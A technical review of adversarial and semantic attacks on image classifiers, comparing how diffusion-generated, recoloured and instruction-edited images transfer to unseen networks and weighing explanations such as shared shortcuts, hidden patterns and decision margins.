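AdvDiff's transfer rate varies so much between studies that it can't depend on the method alone. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) used AdvDiff as a baseline for their own method, RiskyDiff, in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*. Huang and Tang (2025) also used it as a baseline in *ScoreAdv*. All figures below are for ImageNet classes, with ResNet-50 as the source model.

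| Study | AdvDiff fools ResNet-50 | AdvDiff fools unseen networks |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 12.5% | 6.1–8.1% |
| Collins and colleagues | 99.6–99.9% | 31.4–38.9% on average |
| Huang and Tang | 92.1% | 49.7% on average |

The source model's error rate differs so much between Yu and colleagues and Collins and colleagues because they used pushes of different strengths. Yu and colleagues ran the published AdvDiff code with its own settings. Collins and colleagues wrote a version that uses a strong push and retries up to five times, strengthening the push each time.

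A stronger push can't explain much of the difference on unseen networks, because the push mostly adds noise and noise hardly transfers. PGD fools ResNet-50 almost every time but barely raises other networks' error rates. The difference more likely comes from the pictures themselves. According to Yu and colleagues, earlier methods such as AdvDiff give the diffusion model a class number, which has only one meaning. Collins and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the class name as text, which can be ambiguous or too specialised for the generator. If this is right, the 6.1% to 8.1% is close to the error rate for unguided pictures that match their labels, and most of the 31.4% is the error rate for pictures that often don't.

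RiskyDiff is designed to keep its pictures true to the label. It uses a version of Stable Diffusion that accepts an image embedding along with text. For each class, the method draws random embeddings that resemble those of real photographs of the class, and a small network screens out those unlikely to produce errors. Two gradients then steer each denoising step, one to raise the classifier's loss and the other to raise the CLIP similarity between the picture and the class name.

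On ImageNet, pictures made to fool ResNet-50 fooled it 71.5% of the time and fooled three unseen networks 39.0% to 42.6% of the time. Yu and colleagues don't give the error rate for unguided ImageNet pictures from this generator, but they report ResNet-50's error rate with very weak guidance on NICO++, a set of 60 broad categories. With guidance at a hundredth of its usual strength, ResNet-50 was wrong on 6.9% of the pictures. At the usual strength it was wrong on 40.2%, while the three unseen networks were wrong on 12.7%, 8.4% and 6.4%. If the unseen networks' baselines were also around 7%, almost none of the 33-point increase transferred to them. Much of the higher error on ImageNet may therefore come from its fine-grained classes, which are harder to draw correctly.

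RiskyDiff's results also depend on how strictly it enforces the label. On NICO++, ResNet-50's error rate fell from 41.3% with no weight on CLIP similarity to 15.9% with the largest weight. Many of the errors may have come from pictures that no longer matched their labels. But the method scales the combined gradient to a fixed length, so a heavier weight on similarity also weakens the attack.

Yu and colleagues did not take a vote on the labels, but judged them by looking at examples and by retraining networks on the pictures. Retraining a ResNet-50 on RiskyDiff pictures raised its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.4% to 79.7%, while AdvDiff pictures left it unchanged. Badly labelled pictures would be unlikely to help, so the gain is some evidence that most of RiskyDiff's labels are right. Pictures from the same generator without any attack raised accuracy to 79.4%, so the search for errors added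 only 0.3 points.

ScoreAdv also adds a classifier's gradient at each denoising step. It can copy the most important regions of a reference photograph into the picture, and it repeats the process three times, adjusting the starting noise after each round. Images made using ResNet-50 fooled nine other networks 51.2% of the time on average, compared with 49.7% for AdvDiff and 23.8% for PGD. The lead over AdvDiff is too small to mean much with about 1,000 images. PGD's rate is three times what Collins and colleagues measured, so Huang and Tang must have used stronger noise, weaker networks or harder images. Two of their nine networks misclassified 41.4% and 33.9% of the PGD images. The 51.2% is hard to interpret without error rates on clean photographs and unguided pictures.

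### Adversarially trained networks

An adversarially trained network resists faint noise, so it could help to tell hidden noise from visible changes. In *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) measured what adversarial training does and doesn't protect against. They used BigGAN, a large GAN trained on ImageNet, and changed the outputs of the generator's layers as well as its input. For an input a, the altered layer i returns gᵢ(a) + pᵢ instead of gᵢ(a). Changes in the early layers affect shapes and settings, while those in the late layers affect texture and small groups of pixels.

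The search gradually raises the limit on the total size of the changes until the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong answer. People then discard pictures that no longer show the original class. The table lists the average size of the change needed to fool each network, so a higher number means a more robust network. The sizes are comparable only within a column.

| Network | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | All layers |
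|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-50, trained on PGD noise | 33 | 21 | 141 | 36 |
| ResNet-50, trained on FGSM noise | 29 | 22 | 102 | 35 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 97 | 22 | 24 | 36 |

Adversarial training made ResNet-50 14 to 19 times harder to fool with fine changes but about three times easier to fool with coarse ones. Dunn and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks rely more on high-level features and ordinary ones on texture. Adversarial training was "counterproductive", as their abstract calls it, only in the early layers. When the search could use every layer, the adversarially trained networks needed changes more than eight times as large as the ordinary ResNet-50 did. The search also missed smaller changes that would have worked. With all layers available, EfficientNet needed an average change of 36, although 22 was enough in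 the middle layers alone.

This experiment ran a separate search against each network, so its results concern robustness rather than transfer. They predict that adversarial training should reduce transfer when an image relies on fine noise but help little when it relies on visible shapes. Song and colleagues' digits fit this prediction. Adding noise to the generated digits lowered the ordinary ResNet's accuracy by 18.9 points and the adversarially trained ResNet's by only 8.8. On the noise-free digits, the two networks' accuracies differed by one point.

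NatADiff images made using ResNet-50, and aimed at wrong classes similar to the true ones, fooled an adversarially trained ResNet 65.3% of the time and an adversarially trained Inception network 66.8% of the time. They fooled ordinary networks about as often. Collins and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives no meaningful protection against their attack. The result suggests that something visible in the images causes the errors, but adversarial training wouldn't protect against a picture of the wrong kind of crane either.

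A test on an adversarially trained network can separate the effects of noise and visible content only if the network resists noise. Huang and Tang tested two such networks, apparently on images made for Inception-v3. ScoreAdv fooled them 57.6% and 48.1% of the time, close to its average of 49.8% on ordinary unseen networks. PGD noise fooled them 30.8% and 19.0% of the time, compared with an average of 18.9% on the ordinary networks. Because the two networks resisted transferred noise no better than ordinary ones did, we can't tell from their errors on ScoreAdv images whether noise or visible content was responsible.

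## Edits described in words and found without access to the classifier's internals

A search that uses a classifier's gradient can hide faint noise in a realistic picture, which makes it hard to tell whether the visible change caused the error. Some searches use only the classifier's answers or scores, and change only a few colour settings or the words of an editing instruction. They can't tune individual pixels, so hidden noise is unlikely to be why their images fool unseen classifiers. Heavy editing, mistakes by the image editor, or edits that change the correct label may still be the reason.

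### Colour changes

Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift is the simplest search of this kind. It shifts colours at random, but the permitted change in colour strength starts at zero and grows with each trial. It fooled an adversarially trained network almost as easily as an ordinary one, reducing the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 87.3% to 8.4%. A network that had also trained on recoloured pictures kept 69.1% accuracy, which suggests that much of the weakness came from a gap in the training data.

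Hosseini and Poovendran did not test their attack on unseen classifiers, but Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did so in *Natural Color Fool*, using the ImageNet-compatible set. Colour shifts found on ResNet-18 fooled eight unseen networks 37.7% of the time on average. The same networks misclassified about 11% of the original photographs, so the shifts clearly transferred.

The choice of source model made almost no difference to the error rates. Across searches that used four different source models, ResNet-50 misclassified 36.5% to 39.3% of the recoloured pictures, and the small transformer DeiT-S misclassified 22.2% to 24.3%. These rates would probably vary more if each search had exploited quirks of its source model. Strong recolouring seems to cause errors in all the networks, and the search may do little more than discard colour shifts that are too mild. Trying random colour shifts of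 equal strength would test this.

Natural Color Fool, the attack that Yuan and colleagues propose, uses more realistic colours. It divides a photograph into regions such as sky, car and mountain, and draws a colour scheme for each region from a library based on real photographs. It merges these into one target and moves the colours of the whole photograph towards it:

x′ = T(x − m) + m′.

Here x is the colour of a pixel, m and m′ are the average colours of the photograph and the target, and T is a 3-by-3 matrix that matches the spread of the colours. The source model scores 50 such versions, and the attack keeps the one with the largest margin. It then adjusts T with the source model's gradient, repeats the whole procedure ten times and keeps the best result. The attack does need a gradient, but uses it only to change the nine entries of T, which apply to every pixel alike.

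With Inception-v3 as the source model, Natural Color Fool's images fooled eight networks they were not made for 46.8% of the time. Without the gradient step and the repeats, the rate was 34.3%, so choosing among 50 realistic colour schemes produced about two thirds of the increase over the original photographs. Colour seems to cause the errors, since the images raised VGG-19's error rate by 46 points, but by only 11 points when both they and the originals were converted to grey. However, in the study by Fazlija and colleagues, people easily recognised Natural Color Fool's images as modified.

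### How Adversarial Scenario Attack works

An instruction in ordinary language can change much more than colour. Adversarial Scenario Attack (ASA), from Song, Go and Jung, searches for instructions that make a classifier fail on a given photograph. Each round works as follows:

1. Gemma 4 E4B, a small multimodal model from Google, receives the photograph, its true label and a record of earlier attempts. It writes three instructions, which change the background, the weather, and the object's material or colour. It must not replace the object or name another class.
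2. The image editor FLUX.2 [klein] applies each instruction to the photograph.
3. The classifier scores the three edited images, and the attack ranks them by the margin J.
4. The attack records which instruction won. In the next round, Gemma writes more specific versions of the winner and avoids what the losers had in common.
5. The attack combines instructions with "and". It starts with the best one, adds the others in order of their margins, and keeps an addition only if the margin rises. The combined instruction carries over to the next round.
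6. Whenever an image fools the classifier, Gemma compares it with the original photograph. It checks that the main object is the same and that the edit looks plausible. If Gemma rejects the image, it records the reason and the search continues.

In an invented example, a dog in fog has a margin of −0.3, a dog on snow −0.5 and a dog with a bluish coat −0.6. The attack starts with fog and adds snow, which raises the margin to −0.1, so it keeps the snow. Adding the bluish coat lowers the margin to −0.2, so the attack drops that edit and begins the next round with a dog on snow in fog.

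ASA may query the classifier up to 100 times per photograph, with each scored image counting as one query. Within that limit, it fooled each of eight classifiers between 77.9% and 97.7% of the time. The rate was lowest for MambaVision, a recent network that is partly a transformer, and highest for an adversarially trained Inception-v3. It was 94.1% for ResNet-50 and 89.3% for Swin, a transformer. None of the four earlier query-based attacks in the comparison fooled Swin more than 24% of the time.

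Successful attacks needed 6 to 14 queries on average. The first round uses up to five, so most successes came early. This could mean the search is efficient, or that edits of this kind often fool classifiers even without feedback from earlier attempts. If each edit had an independent one-in-three chance of fooling the classifier, at least one of five edits would succeed on 87% of photographs (1 − (2/3)⁵).

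Song, Go and Jung avoid one kind of false success by not counting a class as a wrong answer if the instruction names it, as when an instruction adds a fountain, another ImageNet class, to the background. This affected between 0.9% and 6.5% of the instructions.

The check on the true label is weaker, because Gemma both writes the instructions and judges the results. If it fails to detect that an edit changes the correct label when writing the instruction, it may make the same mistake when judging the result. For example, ImageNet has a class called "wooden spoon", and an instruction to make the spoon look like steel would change the correct label. A human vote would catch such cases, but the main experiments don't include one.

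### Edited images on unseen classifiers

Song, Go and Jung tested images made to fool Swin on ten other classifiers. Their published average success rate of 55.9% includes Swin, and without it the average is 52.6%. Leaving out the classifier the images were made to fool also gives averages of 53.8% for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and 48.9% for ViM, which uses a third kind of design. The table compares ASA with other attacks on Swin. The last column shows how closely the altered images resemble the originals, as measured by DINOv2, a network that extracts general visual features.

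| Attack | Swin wrong | Ten unseen classifiers wrong | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFlow | 5.1% | 4.8% | 0.98 |
| MCGAttack | 23.8% | 20.7% | 0.94 |
| Natural Color Fool | 83.6% | 31.5% | 0.96 |
| ASA | 89.3% | 52.6% | 0.78 |
| DiffAttack | 89.8% | 55.3% | 0.75 |
| ACA | 80.8% | 60.3% | 0.53 |

ASA's images transferred almost as well as those of DiffAttack, which uses the source model's gradient. With ConvNeXt as the source, though, DiffAttack's rate rose to 74.2%.

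The comparison doesn't include error rates on the original photographs, but AdvFlow's results give a rough estimate. AdvFlow barely changes the images and rarely fools even Swin, so its 4.8% on unseen classifiers is probably close to their error rate on the originals. Mistakes the classifiers already made would then explain only about 5 of ASA's 53 points.

The editing itself could explain much more of the transfer. The three attacks that change the images most also have the highest transfer rates, so ASA's images may transfer well mainly because its edits are large. The best control would be to edit the same photographs using instructions from Gemma that nobody had tested on a classifier, combining them as often as ASA does. The similarity score is only a rough guide to the strength of an edit.

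### The same words on new photographs

An instruction can also transfer separately from the image it produced. Song, Go and Jung applied the instructions that had fooled a source model, unchanged, to other photographs of the same class, using 50 photographs for each of 430 classes (21,500 in total). This is a stricter test than image transfer because it removes anything peculiar to the first photograph or to how the editor altered it.

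Instructions found on Swin had an average success rate of 43.4% over eleven classifiers, including Swin. Song, Go and Jung compared these with instructions from a simpler search, which gave Gemma no feedback, didn't combine instructions, and averaged 31.1%. Adding structured guidance and feedback raised the average to 35.3%, and combining instructions raised it to 43.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from combining instructions, which also makes the edits heavier.

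The counting method probably widens the gap. If a search found no successful instruction for a class, all 50 photographs of that class count as failures of the attack, even those the classifier would get wrong unedited. The simpler search presumably left more classes without an instruction. Each instruction it did find had already fooled the source model once, so these instructions are not a random sample.

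The instructions found for Swin fooled ResNet-50 49.5% of the time and Swin itself only 36.7%. Part of this difference existed before any editing. On 5,000 photographs from the same ImageNet validation set, *Instruct2Attack* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reported error rates of 23.5% for ResNet-50 and 18.0% for a Swin network of the same size. If those rates hold here, the edits added about 26 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 19 for Swin.

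The source model had no special weakness to its own instructions in this test, as the next table shows.

| Classifier tested | Instructions from Swin | Instructions from ConvNeXt | Instructions from ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 36.7% | 36.9% | 34.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 33.8% | 34.6% | 31.5% |
| ViM | 40.6% | 40.8% | 39.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 50.1% | 47.3% |
| MambaVision | 31.6% | 32.1% | 30.7% |
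| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 58.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |

Swin did no worse on its own instructions than on ConvNeXt's, and ViM did slightly better on its own than on those from the other two. Error rates depended mostly on which classifier was being tested and hardly at all on where the instructions came from. The searches therefore seem to find edits that are hard for classifiers in general, and weaker classifiers fail on them more often. Swin's failures on 89.3% of the original set were mostly due to something specific to those photographs and their edited versions.

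This supports the idea of a shared weakness but gives little reason to think an attacker needs a good source model, since a list of difficult edits might work just as well. The labels of the 21,500 new images are again in doubt, because an instruction written for one photograph may suit another badly. Song, Go and Jung do not describe having people check that these images still showed the right class.

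*Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* provides some of the missing controls, although it generates new pictures instead of editing photographs. Its method fills in the blanks in a sentence about an animal with details such as number, colour, clothing, gesture and weather. A genetic algorithm keeps the descriptions that cause the most errors and mixes their words. Midjourney generated the pictures, and a ResNet-101 trained to recognise ten animals classified them. Pictures from plain requests for an animal fooled the classifier 1.0% of the time, compared with 29.3% for random words and 85.7% for searched words. Random descriptions therefore caused many errors on their own, and the search added another 56 points.

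The most damaging descriptions often contained "green", "foggy" or "stretching". When six other generators drew pictures from descriptions found with Midjourney, the classifier got 63% to 90% of the pictures wrong. The researchers also used the damaging words to find real photographs through Google. The classifier got 42.0% of these wrong, compared with 14.0% of the photographs found with random words. With about 50 photographs in each group, the gap is too large to put down to chance, and no image generator could have caused it. However, fog can also hide an animal from people, and search results sometimes show the wrong thing.

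The generated pictures also fooled classifiers they were not made for. Those made using a ResNet fooled eleven other classifiers 86% to 92% of the time. Those made using an adversarially trained ConvNeXt fooled it 77% of the time and the other eleven 81% on average, so again the source model was not the easiest to fool. These tests had no random-word control. In a separate test, ten volunteers rated how clearly the pictures showed the intended animal, giving them 8.1 out of 10. The rating was only 3.3 when the search did not reward similarity to the animal's name, so a search over words can easily drift from the true label.

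### Plain edits and tuned edits

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) tested worded edits made without searching for ones that fool a particular classifier. A captioning model describes each photograph. A language model then changes one part of the caption, such as the background, an adjective or another object, and a diffusion editor alters the photograph to match. In one case, the edit turned the huskies pulling a dog sled into schnauzers, and ResNet-50 no longer recognised the sled.

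The team used 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely heavily on context. In one control, the editor rebuilt the photograph with the caption unchanged. In the other, it followed a caption with one word replaced at random.

| Model | Original | Rebuilt, no edit | Random word | LANCE edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
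| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

LANCE's edits lowered the accuracy of all four models by 4 to 8 points, and background changes had the largest effect on their confidence. Damage from the editor can't explain these drops, because rebuilding the photographs barely lowered accuracy. But some edits also changed the true label. Fifteen people checked 50 of the edited images and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If the remaining 5% reflects the rate across all the edited images, changed labels could account for most of ConvNeXt's drop in accuracy and a good part of the other models' drops.

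LANCE's drops of 4 to 8 points are small compared with ASA's transfer rate of about 53%. ASA can combine several edits and keeps only those that fool its source model, while LANCE makes one change at a time and counts every result. The two also used different editors and classes, so we can't tell from the gap how much the search contributed.

Instruct2Attack shows how much the classifier's gradient can strengthen an attack that uses the same instruction. It edits photographs using InstructPix2Pix, with instructions such as "make it in snow". During editing, one set of 4,096 weights controls how strongly the original photograph influences each part of the latent code, and another set of 4,096 controls the influence of the instruction. The attack tunes both sets with the classifier's gradient. A limit on perceptual distance keeps the edited image similar to the original.

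On 500 photographs, the plain snow edit lowered the accuracy of six classifiers by at most 6 points. ResNet-50 fell from 77.4% to 71.6%, and the largest Swin network scored 82.4% on the edited images. After the edit was tuned, ResNet-50 scored 2.0% and the large Swin 8.8%. The visible snow therefore explains very little of the attack's success on its source model, much as plain glasses rarely fooled the face systems in *SemanticAdv*. In the main experiment, purifying the images with another diffusion model raised the large Swin's accuracy from 8.4% to 55.2%, which means many of the errors depended on details that purification removes.

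The tuned images also fooled unseen classifiers. Liu and colleagues report that those with ordinary training averaged 57.2% accuracy on the tuned images, compared with about 80% on the original photographs. Adversarially trained classifiers averaged 39.9%, compared with about 71%. The highest success rate they mention is 82.6%, for images made on the large Swin and tested on ResNet-18. This appears to be the adversarially trained ResNet-18, which already misclassified 47.1% of the original photographs, so the attack added about 36 percentage points to its error rate.

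*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) generates adversarial images directly from instructions and extends the method to 3D objects.

### Multimodal models

Models trained on images and text together are a useful test of transfer because their training differs so much from that of ordinary ImageNet classifiers. CLIP had the largest drop in accuracy of the four models in the *LANCE* experiment, but its accuracy was nearly as low on the random-word edits, so the designed edits lowered it only slightly more than random ones did.

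In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) repeated the genetic search over animal descriptions with a newer image generator, Z-Image, and tested 22 vision-language models on the resulting pictures. A typical description was "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". They kept 100 pictures for each of ten animals. CLIP models identified the animal in only 38.3% of these pictures, where guessing would give 10%. SigLIP 2, a more recent family trained on more data, did best overall. It also held up better than the others when the models had to outline the animals or answer questions about the pictures.

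The search used CLIP to keep the pictures close to the name of the animal, so CLIP was not entirely unseen in this experiment. That should have favoured pictures that CLIP recognises, which makes its low accuracy more striking. But the experiment has no comparison with plain or random-word pictures from Z-Image, so we can't tell from the 38.3% how much of the difficulty came from the search.

Adversarially trained versions of CLIP usually did worse than ordinary CLIP across the study's tests, which also included ImageNet-A and photographs with misleading written labels. Jia and colleagues conclude that the benefits of training against synthetic noise don't carry over to natural changes. The difference between CLIP and SigLIP 2 suggests that broader training helps more, though the two families also differ in training loss and model size. The 22 models included no large commercial multimodal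 models, so the results don't show whether text-described edits that fool CLIP would also fool them.

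## Why an edit found on one classifier might fool another

Errors can carry over from one classifier to another for at least four reasons, and each makes different predictions:

- Shared shortcuts: classifiers trained on similar pictures learn the same unreliable cues, such as short hair for "male". An edit that changes such a cue should fool classifiers with similar training data, push them towards the same wrong answer, and do less to classifiers trained on other pictures.
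- General difficulty: editing makes a picture harder or less familiar for every model. Random edits of equal strength should then do about as much harm as searched ones, the choice of source model should hardly matter, and weaker classifiers should fail most.
- Hidden patterns: the search leaves a faint pixel pattern inside the visible edit, and other models respond to the pattern. Their errors should disappear if someone removes the pattern and keeps the edit.
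- Margin: an example far past the source model's decision boundary is probably past other models' boundaries too. Transfer should then rise with the margin, whatever the edit.

Several of these may be at work in one image, so a high transfer rate doesn't support any one of them in particular.

### Shared shortcuts and general difficulty

Networks trained on ImageNet failed almost completely on ImageNet-A, while the largest web-trained models got most of it right. Shared shortcuts would explain this, but so would general difficulty, because the web-trained models are stronger overall. Balakrishnan and colleagues' tests of two gender classifiers are more informative, because both classifiers did worse on women with short hair despite being trained on different photographs. Short hair doesn't make a portrait blurred or strange, so the classifiers probably relied on the same cue.

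General difficulty fits the results of Adversarial Scenario Attack best, since error rates on new photographs depended on the tested classifier and hardly at all on the source model. For generated images, Song and colleagues favour a related explanation called covariate shift, in which the test pictures come from a different distribution than the training pictures. Ordinary training does not guarantee accuracy in that case.

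But general difficulty can't explain the impersonations in *SemanticAdv*, because making a picture harder to recognize wouldn't by itself make a system accept someone as one particular other person.

### Patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give the best-known account of hidden patterns. They define a feature f as any function that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is

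- useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero
- robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has changed each picture, within a set limit, in the way that lowers y · f(x) most.

A useful feature that fails the stricter test is called non-robust. Furriness might be a robust feature of cats, and a faint texture common in photographs of cats might be a non-robust one. Training rewards a classifier for using both, because both help it predict the label. If two classifiers learn the same faint texture, noise that imitates it will fool both.

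To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong to people. They gave each class a substitute class by a fixed rule, added small noise to each picture until an ordinary network predicted the substitute, and relabelled the picture as that substitute. A picture of a dog might carry the label "cat", though only the noise is related to cats. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

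| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Noise towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Noise towards a fixed substitute class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy, so the noise must have carried real information about the classes. The fixed rule gives the more convincing result, despite its lower accuracy, because the visible features point to the wrong answer. Under random relabelling, a little information about the new class may leak into those features.

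Ilyas and colleagues then tested the link with transfer. They trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, whose noise came from a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. But five designs are few, and those most like ResNet-50 in other ways might rank highest on both measures. Ilyas and colleagues also cite adversarial noise that Preetum Nakkiran designed not to transfer. Networks could not learn a good classifier from it, which fits the theory but also shows that some adversarial noise exploits no useful feature.

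The patterns may be common to only some kinds of model. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features are useful to networks trained on labelled pictures but much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They call these features "paradigm-wise shortcuts". If they are right, these patterns should transfer best between ordinary classifiers trained on labelled data. Most experiments on semantic edits use such classifiers as the unseen ones.

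Even ordinary classifiers differ considerably in which noise fools them. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, repeated FGSM noise made on ResNet-50 fooled a vision transformer only 7.5% of the time, about a fifth as often as it fooled VGG-16. Networks of the same design can also differ. In tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, PGD noise at 4/255 made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 0.4% of the time, while noise made on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time.

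Hidden patterns explain the successes in *SemanticAdv* well, because the same edits almost never worked without the computed pattern. They explain less of NatADiff's transfer, since purification barely lowered the error rates of unseen networks, but purification may miss some patterns. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a photograph's latent code in part of Stable Diffusion, penalizing any pixel value change above 16/255. It averages the loss over random resizings and crops, and smooths the change to the code every ten steps. This produces a smooth pattern but no edit that people could name.

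Patterns made this way on ResNet-50 fooled four transformers 86.5% of the time on average, compared with 72.8% for the best of seven earlier attacks. Against defences that purify the image, the method beat earlier attacks by up to 34.3 points. So an error that survives purification may still come from a hidden pattern, if the pattern is smooth. Some of the 86.5% may come from general damage to the image, since 16/255 is a generous limit and a penalty doesn't enforce it strictly. Testing the transformers on random smooth changes of the same size would show how much.

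### Distance past the boundary

Some attacks stop as soon as the source model gives a wrong answer, and others continue until the model is as confident in the wrong answer as the limit allows. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) uses the second kind because it tends to transfer better.

In a hypothetical example, an edit's strength ranges from 0 to 1, and the source model's answer changes at 0.50. The answers of three unseen classifiers change at 0.45, 0.60 and 0.80. An attack that stops at 0.51 fools one of the three, while an attack that continues to 0.90 fools all of them. The type of edit and the classifiers are the same in both cases, so the difference in transfer comes only from the edit's strength.

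The results from *SemanticAdv* match this prediction: a larger margin raised transfer by more than 50 points for both visible edits and plain noise. The filter behind ImageNet-A also favored large margins, because it kept only photographs that ResNet-50 got badly wrong. But a larger margin usually requires a stronger edit, which also damages the image more in general, so the effects of margin and difficulty are hard to separate unless edit strength stays fixed.

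An edit that fools one classifier by a large margin may still not fool another. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) describes earlier findings that some adversarial examples sit at a point where the source model's loss is high but the loss all around it is low. Other models often lack that isolated high point. These findings led to the hypothesis that examples transfer better when they come from a broad region of high loss. A search over six face attributes probably has little chance of landing on an isolated high point, while a search over hundreds of thousands of blending weights could find one easily.

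### Do different models make the same mistakes?

All four explanations assume that models fail together more often than chance would predict. Researchers can test this directly on pictures that nobody has attacked. The usual measure is error consistency, which *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unusual images, uses to compare models with people. Suppose classifier A is right with probability a and classifier B with probability b. If their errors were independent, both would be right or both would be wrong on a share

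E = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

of the pictures. If the observed share is O, error consistency is

κ = (O − E) / (1 − E).

For two classifiers that are each right 80% of the time, E is 0.68. If they are both right or both wrong on 84% of pictures, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. In *LAION-C*, κ between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. People and networks learn to see in very different ways, so their shared errors are some evidence that certain pictures are hard in themselves.

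κ is an imperfect guide to transfer. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) discusses how κ depends on the accuracy of the two classifiers and how uncertain estimates of it are. Suppose A is right on 95% of pictures and B on 70%. Even if B is wrong on every picture A gets wrong, they agree on only 75% of pictures, and κ can't exceed 0.22. A low κ between a strong classifier and a weak one therefore doesn't mean that their errors are unrelated. κ also doesn't measure whether the two gave the same wrong answer.

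Classifiers' errors cluster on particular images. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports that every model it tested misclassified the same 823 skin images, when chance would produce between 0 and 3. The chance figure assumes that all images are equally hard, though, and any variation in difficulty would raise it. The result rules out independent errors, but either shared shortcuts or generally hard images could explain it.

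Errors that models share also seem more likely to persist when the image changes. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) checked whether models repeated their wrong answers after the original images were altered. In one set of tests, models repeated 61.5% of the wrong answers that at least three quarters of the models from other families also gave, and 27.1% of those that at most a quarter gave. In another set, the figures were 18.7% and 6.4%. The comparison doesn't control for confidence, so larger margins could explain the difference, and some of the shared errors may be correct answers to mislabelled images.

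Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests and 60% on another, at least about twice what the baselines predicted. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. Accurate models may share subtler shortcuts, or they may make so few real errors that faulty answer keys account for more of their recorded errors.

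Choosing a model from another family doesn't guarantee independent errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), two models' errors on the same dataset were positively correlated in at least 89% of the combinations tested, and mixing families changed the amount of shared error by less than one point. A transfer test on a classifier from another family may therefore be less independent than it seems.

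None of these studies searched for edits that fool a classifier, so they measure how often classifiers make the same errors without such a search, not how often the edits transfer. Two classifiers can share many ordinary errors and still be fooled by different adversarial noise.

### Why small changes to a latent code add up

Mathematical arguments explain why a search succeeds on its own source model. Song and colleagues extend the linear argument about pixel noise to generators. Suppose a generator always draws the requested class y, and the classifier's score for the generated picture is roughly linear in the latent code z:

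score ≈ w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_m z_m + b.

As with pixels, moving each of the m entries by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_m|), or about εm if each slope has a size near 1. With 100 entries and ε at 0.1, the shift is about 10, even though no entry moves far. Because we assume a perfect generator, the picture still shows the right class.

Real generators make mistakes, so Song and colleagues also argue that the classifier is more likely to be at fault when the two disagree. They prove a limit on how far the outputs of a random linear function can move when each of its m inputs moves by at most ε. With probability 1 − p, the average change over n outputs is at most

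4εK · √(m(m ln 2 + ln(1/p)) / n) + εKm,

where K is the largest size that any slope can have. The limit is low for functions with few inputs and many outputs, such as a generator, and high for functions with many inputs and few outputs, such as a classifier. Take a generator that turns 128 numbers into a digit of 784 pixels, and a classifier that turns the 784 pixels into ten scores. With equal ε and K and p at 0.05, the limit for the classifier is about 11 times as high.

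This only weakly supports the conclusion. A function with a high limit may still be stable, and the proof requires independent slopes, which training doesn't produce. In one of the team's own experiments, people also rejected more than 40% of the generated 1s, so the generator is sometimes at fault.

### A bound that grows with the number of attributes

Joshi and colleagues limit the error of a linear classifier under attack. In their model, the pictures of two classes form round clouds centred at θ and −θ, each with standard deviation σ. The classifier answers with the sign of w · x, where w has length one. The attacker may move a picture along k fixed directions, the columns of a matrix U, as long as no pixel value changes by more than ε. These directions stand for the editable attributes. As long as w · θ is at least kc,

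error ≤ exp(−(w · θ − kc)² / (2σ²)), where c = ‖U‖ · ‖wᵀU‖ · ε.

The alignment w · θ measures how well the classifier separates the classes, and c is how much each attribute can reduce it. The norm ‖U‖ measures the size of the directions, and ‖wᵀU‖ is the classifier's strongest response to any one of them.

In the table, σ is 1, the alignment is 3 and c is 0.2. The last column gives the actual error under an attacker who could use the full 0.2 per attribute on every picture.

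| Attributes k | Alignment left | Error the bound permits | Error if the attacker uses it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 15 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The upper bound on the error grows quickly with k, and at 15 attributes it no longer rules out any error. The real error may be far lower than the bound.

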